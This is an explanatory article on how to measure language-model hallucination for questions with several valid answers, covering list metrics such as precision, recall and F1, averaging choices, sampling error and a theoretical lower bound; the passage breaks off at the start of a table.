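# Measuring hallucination when a question has several valid answers

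## Questions with several valid answers and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it is fluent and confident but false. To compare models, they ask each one the same set of test questions, called a benchmark, and count how often it hallucinates. Many ordinary questions have several right answers, but the best-known benchmarks of factual knowledge contain only questions with one.

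The question "Which countries border Austria?" has eight correct answers: Germany, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Italy, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. Suppose a model names the first six, leaves out the last two, and adds Croatia and Poland. The additions are wrong but understandable, since both countries are close to Austria. A grader who can only mark the whole reply right or wrong has to mark it wrong, and would give the same mark to a model that named Peru and Japan.

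A valid answer is true and meets every condition in the question. The valid set is all the valid answers to a question, whether or not anyone has listed them. In this example, it has eight members. A spurious answer is one that the model offers as valid but that is not in the valid set, such as Croatia. Bavaria would also be spurious because, although it borders Austria, it is not a country.

### Four kinds of question

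How much the two missing countries count against the model depends on what the user wanted.

Sometimes any one valid answer will do. "Name a country that borders Austria" has eight valid answers, and each is complete on its own, so a model that answers Germany one time and Slovenia the next is right both times. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. Any desert animal is a valid answer, and a model can name one with confidence. If it has no information about any, it should state that or look one up.

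The same researchers built a dataset that shows how much the right response depends on a question's wording. They started from questions with several answers and had a language model rewrite each into three versions, which people then checked. The first version narrows the question until only one answer is valid. The second asks for any one of the answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third removes so much context that nobody could answer without asking what the user meant. For Austria, the three versions might be "Which principality borders Austria?", "Name a country that borders Austria" and "Which principality borders that country?"

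Users often want all the valid answers to a question. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), whose benchmark *ListQA* contains 9,045 such questions, give the examples of a traveller who asks which direct routes an airline has launched since 2022 and a clinician who asks which drugs regulators approved for a condition in a given period. A correct response contains every valid answer and nothing else, so a response can fail by including invalid answers or by omitting valid ones. Researchers measure the first failure with precision (the share of the given answers that are valid) and the second with recall (the share of the valid answers that the model gave). Questions in *ListQA* have three to ten answers, while those in an older benchmark, *QAMPARI* (2022), have at least five and an average of thirteen.

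Other questions have several answers only because their wording has several readings. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) defines an ambiguous question as one whose correct answer changes with the interpretation. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and went on general release on 16 November. Each date answers a different question, so the two do not form a list as Austria's neighbours do. A correct response in the *AmbigQA* task gives both dates and states which reading each one answers.

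This kind of ambiguity is common. Min and colleagues studied real Google searches and found more than one answer for over half of the questions in the portions they annotated most thoroughly. Much of the ambiguity becomes apparent only after reading up on the subject. For example, a question about the season in which two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* get married seems clear unless you know that they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7.

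Researchers disagree about what a model should do when a question has several valid answers. *AQuA* (2026), which concerns questions about images, distinguishes three acceptable strategies: infer the intended meaning from context, list the two or three plausible options, or ask the user to clarify. Min and colleagues prefer to give every answer at once, which saves the user another round of conversation. Goloburda and colleagues accept only a request for clarification. These last two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Min and colleagues took their questions from real searches, while Goloburda and colleagues made theirs vague on purpose. Listing the answers makes sense when a question has few readings. If a film has two release dates, for example, a model can state both in a sentence. Asking makes sense for a question like "Which principality borders that country?", which has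 about as many readings as there are countries.

Finally, the valid set may be too large or too open to list, as with a request for papers on a subject. The right response is a selection of valid answers with no spurious ones and no suggestion that the selection is complete. Missing papers are not a fault. A checker can still check whether each paper exists and is on the subject, but cannot say what share of the valid set the model found, since nobody knows how big the set is. Benchmark makers mostly avoid such questions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran capped their lists at ten items because longer ones would test exhaustive enumeration, and they excluded subjective requests, such as one for the ten best vegan restaurants in New York, where the "right" answer depends on whose ranking one consults.

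There is no sharp line between a long list of answers and an open one. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that search the web. One of its examples is a request to identify all clinical trials for mRNA vaccines that began in 2024. The number of trials is finite, but a single page may not list them all, so the agent has to decide when to stop looking and distinguish "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". Min and colleagues had the same difficulty with ambiguous wording, because even expert annotators could not be sure that they had found every interpretation.

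### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models." For questions with several valid answers, a working definition of a hallucination is therefore a plausible answer outside the valid set. The word "plausible" excludes gibberish, but current models rarely produce it, so in practice nearly every wrong answer is a hallucination.

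*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, gives the formal version. It divides the plausible responses to a prompt *c* into a set of valid responses, V_c, and a set of errors, E_c. A model's error rate is the probability that a response drawn from it is an error. If the prompt asks for a person's birthday, E_c contains the 364 wrong dates, while V_c contains the right date and "I don't know", because the paper counts abstentions as valid. The paper also mentions a common alternative definition, on which a hallucination is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. An updated version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same division.

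The number of valid responses has a direct effect on what the theory can prove. The central theorem concerns models fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It sets a floor under their error rate:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (largest V_c ÷ smallest E_c) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's own probabilities, used to classify responses as valid or invalid, give the wrong label on a test set that is half valid responses and half random errors. The term δ measures miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. The middle term is the number of valid responses divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is 2 ÷ 364, about half a percentage point, which hardly matters. For "Name a country that borders Austria", if the plausible answers are the 192 other members of the United Nations,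 there are nine valid responses (eight neighbours and one abstention) and 184 errors, so the term reduces the lower bound by nearly five percentage points. For desert animals the reduction would be much larger. The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee for such questions, but this does not mean that models hallucinate less on them.

For lists, the division needs two adjustments. An abstention is not an answer, so it makes more sense to count it separately from the valid answers. The larger problem is that Kalai and colleagues classify whole responses, and any response with at least one falsehood is an error. Croatia alone would make the Austria reply an error, just like a reply with eight wrong countries. Kalai and colleagues recognise this difficulty and say that for open-ended prompts, such as a request for a biography, it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination according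 to the number of errors. Applying their division to each item does this, and the Austria reply then contains six valid answers and two hallucinations.

The two missing countries are omissions, not hallucinations, because leaving out Switzerland is not a false claim about it. But if the model writes that Austria's *only* neighbours are Germany and Italy, the sentence is false even though both items are valid.

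A model abstains when it refuses to answer or leaves out an item it is uncertain about. In a list, an item left out for uncertainty is hard to tell from an ordinary omission. If Liechtenstein is missing, the reader cannot tell whether the model lacked the fact or was too uncertain to include it. Adding "there may be others" at least warns the user to check.

A right answer in different words is not a hallucination. "The Czech Republic" and "Czechia" are the same country, just as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" are the same person in an example from Min and colleagues. A careless grader can mark the unfamiliar name as wrong, or give credit twice to a model that lists the same country under two names. Many benchmarks now use a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer matches a reference answer.

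The judge model compares the model's answers with a reference list, the answers that the benchmark's makers recorded as valid. Ideally, the list contains every valid answer and no invalid ones. But if the makers left out Liechtenstein, a model that names all eight of Austria's neighbours will appear to have hallucinated one.

### Why benchmarks ask for a single answer

All of these complications disappear when a question has one undisputed answer, which is largely why benchmark makers prefer such questions. The most influential example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Its makers, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that arbitrary claims are hard to check and that long responses can contain dozens of them. They made the problem tractable and the grading fast by requiring "a single, indisputable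 answer" to each question.

Because each question had to have only one right answer, the writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. They had to ask which city or which company, and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". A second person then answered each question independently, and the makers dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. Some questions with several answers still got through. One was about an exhibition that had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, and the car had been there in both 2014 and 2015. After checking 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, and they list multiple correct answers among the most common causes.

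Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Among other changes, they removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources pointed to more than one answer. They also added acceptable ranges for numerical answers. For example, the longitude of Lilongwe can be anywhere from 33.7586 to 33.8022. So even a question with a single answer can have many answers in its valid set if the answer is a measurement.

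Gupta and colleagues, whose benchmark asks mainly for lists, call the single-answer format a deliberate and highly effective strategy because it made automatic grading cheap and objective. Single answers also stay correct longer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that a reference list is correct only while every entry is. If each entry had an independent 2% chance of going out of date in a year, a list of ten would have an 18% chance of containing at least one outdated entry by the end of that year.

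SimpleQA's judge model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored a certain World Cup goal, and a reply that names the right player along with a wrong one is graded incorrect. This is fair for a question with one answer, because otherwise a model could list the whole team and be graded correct. But for the Austria question, the same rule discards nearly all the useful information, such as how many neighbours the model found and how many it made up.

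The usual hallucination rate is based on the same three grades. OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined the remaining 1%. Each reply gets exactly one grade, so the shares add up to 100%. OpenAI introduces the scheme specifically for questions with a single right answer. The Austria reply, by contrast, gives some right answers and some wrong ones, and leaves others out. Kalai and colleagues describe the three-way split as deliberately simple, and in 2026 they were still using SimpleQA to test models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

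Wei and colleagues acknowledge SimpleQA's main limitation, which is that it leaves open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long responses containing many facts. Single-answer benchmarks also reward a model for finding one fact without testing whether it can find all of them, a problem Gupta and colleagues call the "Comprehensiveness Gap". Nor does SimpleQA test how models handle ambiguity, because its writers worked hard to remove it from their questions. *AmbigQA* suggests that about half the questions people type into Google are ambiguous.

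## Measuring hallucination in a list of answers

Marking each item separately gives six correct answers, two spurious ones and two missing ones for the Austria reply. The usual measures of a list all combine these counts. In the table, *c*, *s* and *m* are the numbers of correct, spurious and missing answers.

| Measure | Formula | Austria reply |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | c ÷ (c + s) | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
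| Spurious share | s ÷ (c + s), or 1 − precision | 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 |
| Spurious-to-correct ratio, r | s ÷ c | 2 ÷ 6 = 1/3 |
| Recall | c ÷ (c + m) | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.75 |
| Exact set match | 1 if s and m are both 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The spurious share is the most direct hallucination rate for a list, because it counts false answers but not omissions, which recall covers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. With c correct, s spurious and m missing answers, F1 is 2c ÷ (2c + s + m). For a given number of correct answers, one spurious answer therefore lowers F1 as much as one missing answer. Precision and recall are equal in this example only because the reply has as many spurious answers as missing ones.

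The formulas require the set of all valid answers, but researchers rarely have it, so they use a reference list instead. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) computes precision and recall against such a list for questions like which teams Lionel Messi has played for.

### Precision and the spurious-to-correct ratio

Precision and r contain the same information. Dividing the top and bottom of c ÷ (c + s) by c gives

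precision = 1 ÷ (1 + r), and therefore r = (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

For the Austria reply, 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) is 0.75, as it should be.

Precision lies between 0 and 1, while r starts at 0 and has no upper limit. At a precision of 0.5, r is 1, meaning one spurious answer for each correct one. At a precision of 0.1, r is 9, and at 0.01 it is 99. If a list contains only spurious answers, r is infinite.

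The same drop in precision can therefore create very different amounts of extra work for someone who has to sort correct answers from spurious ones. When precision drops from 0.9 to 0.8, r, the number of spurious answers per correct one, rises from 0.11 to 0.25, or about one more spurious answer for every seven correct ones. When precision drops from 0.2 to 0.1, r rises from 4 to 9, which is five more spurious answers for every correct one.

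### Why a list needs two numbers

Suppose a model answers the Austria question with only "Germany". It has not hallucinated, but it has missed the other seven neighbours. Another model lists 40 European countries, including all eight neighbours. Because 32 of those countries are wrong answers, the list does little to help the reader identify the neighbours.

| Response | Precision | r | Recall | F1 |
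|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| The Austria reply | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 40 European countries | 0.20 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Fidelity is how closely the given answers match the valid set. A list can depart from that set by including invalid answers or by omitting valid ones, and a low hallucination rate is evidence only that the model includes few invalid answers. A model can bring its spurious share close to zero by giving only the answers it is surest of, or its recall close to one by padding its lists.

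Models do give short, safe lists in practice. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe a question asking which works by the singer Dua Lipa were nominated for a choreography award between 2017 and 2024, and in which years. The model gave two of the four correct answers and no wrong ones, so its precision was 1.00, its recall 0.5 and its F1 0.67. Another of their examples asks for the four films that won a South African award between 2017 and 2022. The model named three of them and added *Wonderlus*, which was nominated but did not win. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75, as they were for the Austria reply. Like Croatia, *Wonderlus* is a wrong answer closely related to the right ones.

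F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is convenient for ranking models but hides why a score is low. "Germany" alone leaves out valid answers and the list of 40 countries includes wrong ones, yet their F1 scores are fairly similar. F1 also rates the list of 40 higher, although many users would prefer one reliable answer. Gupta and colleagues chose F1 as their main measure partly because it penalises padding, but the penalty is not always large enough to make guessing lower the score.

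Exact set match is the strictest measure. Suppose a model never adds a wrong country and has an independent 95% chance of recalling each of Austria's eight neighbours. Its average recall is 0.95, but it gives the complete list only 66% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested AI agents that search the web. The best agent, Gemini Deep Research, had an average F1 of 81.9% but an exact match on only 66.1% of the questions. Some of its lists lacked an obscure item, and others were complete but contained something extra. Exact match suits a user who will feed the list straight into another program, but it is too coarse for most other users because it gives no partial credit.

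### An early example: Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues at Meta and ETH Zürich reported the two sides separately in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). They had a model check its own lists in four steps. The model drafts a list, writes questions to test the draft, answers them, and then writes a final list based on its answers. In the better versions, the model cannot see the draft while answering the questions, because otherwise it tends to repeat its mistakes.

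In one example, a model was asked to list politicians born in New York, and its draft included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, the model answered Chicago and Boston, and the final list omitted both names.

The main list test had 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with different professions and cities. The reference lists came from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and typically had about 600 names each, while the models gave only a few. Recall would have been close to zero for any method, and an answer to a question about "some" politicians need not list them all. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore reported precision, calculated over all the answers together, along with the average numbers of correct and hallucinated names per question. The last column of the table is calculated from those averages.

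| Model and method | Precision | Correct per question | Spurious per question | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, reasoning step by step | 0.08 | 0.75 | 8.92 | 11.9 |
| Llama 65B, no checking | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 5.0 |
| Llama 65B, checking in two steps | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.8 |

Checking removed 77% of the spurious names and 36% of the correct ones. Over the 56 questions, spurious names fell from roughly 165 to 38, and correct names from roughly 33 to 21. Precision more than doubled, but precision alone doesn't show how many correct names were lost. Dhuliawala and colleagues call that loss relatively small, which is fair by count, since the method removed about eleven spurious names for each correct one. For a user who wanted as many real politicians as possible and was willing to check the names, losing a third of the correct ones is a large loss.

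F1 would have shown only the loss of correct names, because with 600 valid names and a handful of answers, it depends almost entirely on how many correct names the model gives. Calculated from these averages, F1 would have fallen from about 0.20% to 0.13%. When the valid set is far larger than any list a user wants, counts of correct and spurious answers are more informative than F1.

The first row of the table shows padding in a real model. Llama 2 gave the most correct names per question, but it also gave nearly twelve incorrect names for every correct one.

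Precision can improve without a loss of correct answers. On a second test, of 418 questions with a few short answers each, such as who invented the printing press and when, another version of the same method raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. The models in these experiments are long out of date, so the numbers are now useful only as an example of how to report the trade-off between precision and recall.

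### Averaging over many questions

A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, and how its makers combine the results can change the hallucination rate more than switching models would. Suppose a model gives one spurious answer to question 1 and nine answers to question 2, eight correct and one spurious.

| Way of combining | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled spurious share | 2 spurious ÷ 10 answers | 20% |
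| Average spurious share per question | (100% + 11%) ÷ 2 | 56% |
| Share of responses with any error | 2 ÷ 2 | 100% |

All three figures correctly describe the same ten answers. The pooled share, also called the micro-average, is the chance that an answer drawn at random from everything the model wrote is spurious. It is the right figure for someone who collects the answers to many questions into one database and wants to know how much of it is false. Long lists affect it most because they contribute more answers.

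The average per question, or macro-average, gives each question equal weight. It suits a user who will ask one question and wants to know what share of the list to distrust. A one-item list counts as much as a nine-item list, so a few short lists of wrong answers can raise the average sharply.

The share of responses with any error matters to people who act on a whole list without checking it, such as someone who copies a list of a patient's drug allergies into a form. This share rises with the length of the list even when the model's accuracy on each item stays the same. If each item has an independent 5% chance of being spurious, a list of three contains an error 14% of the time and a list of ten 40% of the time.

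Answer length can even reverse a ranking. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested systems that look up passages of law and answer from them. They split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that a checker can verify separately, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. On 149 questions about the European Union's data protection law, a system built on GPT-4 hallucinated 2.9% of its claims, and one built on Mixtral, a smaller open model, hallucinated 4.7%. But 30.9% of the GPT-4 system's answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, compared with 21.5% of the Mixtral system's.

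The GPT-4 system wrote an average of 13.5 claims per answer, and the Mixtral system wrote 6.0. If errors occurred independently at the published per-claim rates, about 33% of the GPT-4 system's answers and 25% of the Mixtral system's would contain at least one, which is close to what Das and colleagues observed. So most of the reversal comes from answer length. The GPT-4 system was more accurate per claim but more likely to have an error somewhere in its answer, so which system is better depends on whether the reader checks individual claims or trusts whole answers.

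Even a clear definition can leave it unclear how a rate was averaged. Das and colleagues define the claim rate as the share of hallucinated claims among all the claims a system generated, which seems to mean pooling claims across answers. They report 1.5% for their system with the lowest rate, which is built on GPT-5, but their own counts of 51 hallucinated claims in 149 answers, with an average of 17.9 claims each, give a pooled rate of 1.9%. The published figure is probably an average of per-answer rates, because they report it with a standard deviation across answers. The difference is small here, but in the two-question example the two ways of averaging give 20% and 56%.

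They also report how many answers contained one hallucinated claim, how many contained two, and so on. Of the GPT-4 system's 46 faulty answers, 32 had exactly one. One answer from another system had eight. An average can't distinguish many slightly flawed answers from a few badly flawed ones, so this breakdown is worth including whenever there is room.

OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares GPT-5 with earlier models on real ChatGPT use, showing three figures side by side.

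| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is a partial substitute for recall, which can't be measured directly because nobody can list every true claim that a response might have contained. If a model cut its errors by saying much less, its figure in that column would fall. Gpt-5-thinking had about a third of o3's error rate and made only 6% fewer correct claims, so writing less explains little of the improvement. The 4.8% in the middle column is much lower than the error rate for individual claims would suggest, probably because it counts only major errors. If 4.5% of claims were wrong and the errors fell at random, nearly 30% of responses would contain at least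 one.

Some researchers define the hallucination rate as a per-question average. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to summarise the information on a given topic in a set of documents as a list of bullet points. For each summary, they calculated the share of points that matched nothing on the reference list, then averaged those shares over all the summaries. They call this the false discovery rate, the statistical term for the share of reported findings that are false. For a single list, it is the same as the spurious share. They also reported average recall.

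The average rate reached 45% for news articles and 75% for conversations. These rates use a broad sense of "hallucination". The researchers read more than 700 points themselves and found that most of the errors were points that did not follow the instructions, for instance by straying from the topic, or that were too general to be useful. Such a point may be true, but it is spurious, like Bavaria in a list of countries, because it does not meet the conditions of the question.

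When the researchers increased the number of documents from two to ten, recall fell for the models in general, while the hallucination rate of most of them moved by no more than five points. The hallucination rate alone would not have shown that the longer task was harder. Filtering the finished summaries involved the same tradeoff as Chain-of-Verification, on a smaller scale. It removed up to 7 percentage points of hallucinated content and up to 6% of the relevant information. When the researchers asked only for points that several documents shared, the summaries became shorter but the average hallucination rate rose, by about 10 points for news.

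Averaging r takes more care than averaging precision. In the two-question example, r is infinite for question 1, so the average is infinite however good the other lists are. It is better to add up the counts before dividing, which gives 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25, and to report separately how many questions received no correct answer.

The overall F1 for a set of questions depends on how one averages. One can calculate F1 for each question and average the results, or average precision and recall first and calculate F1 from those averages. For the "Germany" response and the list of 40 countries, the first method gives 0.28 and the second 0.58. The second is higher because the perfect precision of one list makes up for the poor precision of the other, even though both lists are bad. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the two methods can differ by as much as 0.5 and showed that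 they can rank systems differently. They studied programs that sort items into classes, but the same arithmetic applies to questions. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, and at least saying which method one used. Gupta and colleagues calculate F1 for each question first, as do Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran.

One can also average scores over kinds of question. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* does this because some kinds, such as questions about which languages a person speaks, may be easier than others and could inflate a pooled score.

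### Empty lists and repeated answers

A model that declines to answer gives an empty list, for which precision is 0 ÷ 0. Opitz and Burst set precision to zero in such cases, which is a common convention. This works for F1, which should be zero when there were correct answers to find and the list contains none. But it is a bad convention for a hallucination rate, because the spurious share is 1 minus precision, so an empty list would be recorded as 100% hallucinated.

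Suppose the model in the two-question example declines a third question. The pooled spurious share stays at 20%, because an empty list adds nothing to either count. The average spurious share per question is 70% if the empty list counts as having zero precision, 37% if it counts as having zero spurious share, and 56% if it is left out. Leaving it out is the clearest choice, as long as the share of questions the model declined is also reported. Otherwise, a model could get an excellent rate by answering only the easiest question.

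Sometimes an empty list is the right response, as when a user asks which countries share a land border with Iceland. Recall is then undefined, and any answer is spurious. These questions are best scored separately, by how often the model gives any answer. Belem and colleagues did so with 250 cases in which the documents contained nothing on the requested topic. They told the models to write "No insights found" in that situation, but GPT-4o produced a summary up to 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79%.

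Repeated answers raise a smaller problem. Suppose a model names all eight of Austria's neighbours but lists both "Czechia" and "the Czech Republic". If the grader merges the two, precision is 1. If the grader credits both, the model has nine correct answers out of a possible eight, and recall exceeds its maximum of 1. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran pair each given answer with at most one entry on the reference list and mark any unpaired answers as incorrect, so precision would be 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89.

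Gupta and colleagues define their measures over distinct answers, which should keep repeats from counting as errors. But they report that agents that fail to recognise two names for the same thing produce inflated lists and lower precision, so some repeats evidently still count as errors. That may be reasonable in a test of research skill, where removing duplicates is part of the task. For a hallucination rate, the grader should merge repeats before counting, because a correct answer is still correct when it is repeated. Repeated wrong answers should be merged too, so a model that lists both "Croatia" and "the Republic of Croatia" among the countries bordering Austria has made one error.

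## Measuring hallucination when the model gives one answer at a time

When a question asks for any one valid answer, as with "Name a country that borders Austria", each reply is either valid or spurious. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer "Germany" one time and "Croatia", which does not border Austria, the next. The natural definition of the hallucination rate for such a question is therefore the probability that an answer sampled from the model is spurious.

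Suppose two imaginary models are asked many times to name a country that borders Austria. Model A always answers "Germany". Model B names each of Austria's eight neighbours 11.25% of the time, which adds up to 90%, and wrongly names Croatia and Poland 5% of the time each. Model A's error rate is zero, and Model B's is 10%.

### Estimating the rate from samples

Researchers can estimate the hallucination rate by asking the same question many times and dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of attempts. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because a model may avoid repeating an answer it has already given in the same one. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten separate times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, but the correct answer is 1.

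If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the estimate from *n* attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The estimate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time. For Model B, this margin is 1.9 percentage points either way with 1,000 attempts, but 13 points with 20 attempts, which is more than the rate itself. With so few attempts, the Wilson interval, which never extends below zero, is a better choice. If 2 of 20 answers are spurious, it runs from 3% to 30%.

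A model that sometimes hallucinates can still give many valid answers in a row. Model B, for example, has a 12% chance of giving 20. As a rule of thumb, if *n* attempts produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which is 15% for 20 attempts and 1% for 300.

For a whole benchmark, adding questions usually reduces the margin of error more than repeating them does. Suppose a model always errs on 10% of questions and never on the others, so repeating a question adds no information. Asking 1,000 questions once each gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points, while asking 50 questions 20 times each gives the same number of answers but a margin of 8 points.

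The rate also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Model B would then always name a real neighbour, and the test would miss the errors that the model makes one time in ten at its normal temperature. A test should therefore use the same temperature that users get.

If a model is asked 100 questions, declines 50 and answers 10 incorrectly, its error rate is 10% by Kalai and colleagues' definition, which counts abstentions as valid. But 20% of the answers it gives are wrong, and that is the rate that matters to a user who has received an answer.

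### Why one reference answer is not enough

If a benchmark lists only "Germany" as the right answer, Model A gets a perfect score and Model B appears to be wrong 88.75% of the time. If it lists only "Slovenia", Model A appears to be wrong every time. Averaged over the eight answers the benchmark could list, the apparent error rate is 87.5% for Model A and 88.75% for Model B. These rates differ by only 1.25 percentage points, even though Model A never errs and Model B errs 10% of the time.

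If a question has *k* valid answers and a benchmark's makers record only one of them, chosen at random, a model with a true error rate of *e* has an expected measured error rate of 1 − (1 − *e*)/*k*. For example, a model that is always right would be marked wrong about half the time on questions with two valid answers.

When there is no reference answer, counting every answer except the model's most common one as an error works no better. In 20 attempts, Model B's most common answer will typically appear four or five times, so this method would mark 15 or 16 answers as wrong when only about two are.

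The most common answer can also be false. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) found this problem when they considered training several generators on separate batches of data and taking a vote. Most of the generators may be right but give different valid outputs, so a few that agree on the same invalid output can win. If seven models each name a different neighbour of Austria and three say "Croatia", which does not border Austria, Croatia wins with three votes.

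A similar problem affects methods that make a model abstain when its answers differ. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple one on SimpleQA, where each question has a single right answer. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions, but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. If Model B used this check on the Austria question and treated different countries as inconsistent, it would abstain 89% of the time, although 90% of its answers are valid. To avoid this, the check would have to account for the fact that "Germany" and "Slovenia" can both be right.

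All these methods count variation among valid answers as error. The solution is to check each answer against the full set of valid answers, or to verify it directly, for instance on a map.

### Variety and repeated answers

Model A has the lower error rate, and it is the better model for someone who asks once and needs any one neighbour of Austria. But it never names the other seven neighbours, which matters to a teacher who wants a different country for each pupil. The same lack of variety matters when a million people ask for a book recommendation and all get the same book.

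A simple way to measure variety is to count the distinct valid answers over a fixed number of attempts. Model A always scores one. The table gives Model B's average results and the spurious share calculated from those averages.

| Attempts | Distinct valid answers | Distinct false answers | Spurious share after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 11% |
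| 20 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 15% |
| 100 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% |

If an answer has probability *q* on a single attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Over 20 attempts, the model gives on average 8 × (1 − 0.8875²⁰), or 7.3, different valid answers and 2 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or 1.3, different false ones.

Model B's error rate stays at 10%, but the spurious share of its distinct answers doubles. Once it has given all eight neighbours, any further valid answer is a repeat, but it can still add false answers until it has given both. The gap between error rate and spurious share can be much larger. A model that answers "Germany" 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 49 false countries has an error rate of 1%, but with enough attempts, 49 of its 50 distinct answers will be false.

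Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, point out the same effect in a theoretical setting. An algorithm can have a low error rate even though a large share of its distinct outputs are false, because it repeats the correct ones more often. They therefore also study a version in which the algorithm may not repeat an output. The error rate per attempt is the right figure for someone who asks once, but someone who asks many times and merges the answers into a list needs the share of distinct answers that are false.

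### How generating valid answers relates to recognising them

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound for pretrained models, which links generating errors to misclassifying responses. This bound also concerns single sampled responses. The bound's exact form and proof show why extra valid answers weaken it.

Let X be the set of all pairs (*c*, *r*) of a prompt *c* and a plausible response *r*. X divides into valid pairs V and errors E, and the plausible responses to a single prompt *c* likewise divide into V_c and E_c. The training data follow a distribution *p*, and the model has learned a distribution p̂. The model's error rate, err, is p̂(E).

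The model acts as a classifier by accepting any response whose probability is above a threshold, 1/min_c |E_c|. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), comes from the test set that is half random errors, with the valid half drawn from the training distribution. As Kalai and colleagues state the theorem, for any *p* with p(E) = 0 and any pretrained model p̂,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − (max_c |V_c| / min_c |E_c|) − δ,

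where δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)| and T = {(c, r) ∈ X : p̂(r | c) > 1/min_c |E_c|}.

The condition p(E) = 0 means that the training data contain no errors. T is the set of responses above the threshold, so δ is the difference between the probability the model assigns to T and the probability of T in the training data. Without prompts, the middle term is |V|/|E|.

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. For a single prompt with K errors, the threshold is 1/K. Each error above the threshold adds 1/(2K) to the misclassification rate, because half the test consists of errors chosen at random from the K possible ones. The model generates each of these errors with a probability of more than 1/K, so its total probability of generating errors above the threshold is at least twice what they add to the misclassification rate.

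Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid responses that it rejects. If the training data often contain such responses, the model must also put a similar amount of probability below the threshold, give or take δ. Each valid response there can have a probability of at most 1/K, so *k* valid responses can account for at most *k*/K, which is the correction term. The rest of the probability below the threshold must go to errors.

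For the Austria question, the plausible answers are the 192 other members of the United Nations, so the correction is 9/184, or 4.9%. The table applies the theorem to Models A and B, and to a model that knows nothing and guesses evenly among the 192 countries. It assumes that the training data name all eight neighbours equally often.

| Model | Actual error rate | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound |
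|---|---|---|---|---|
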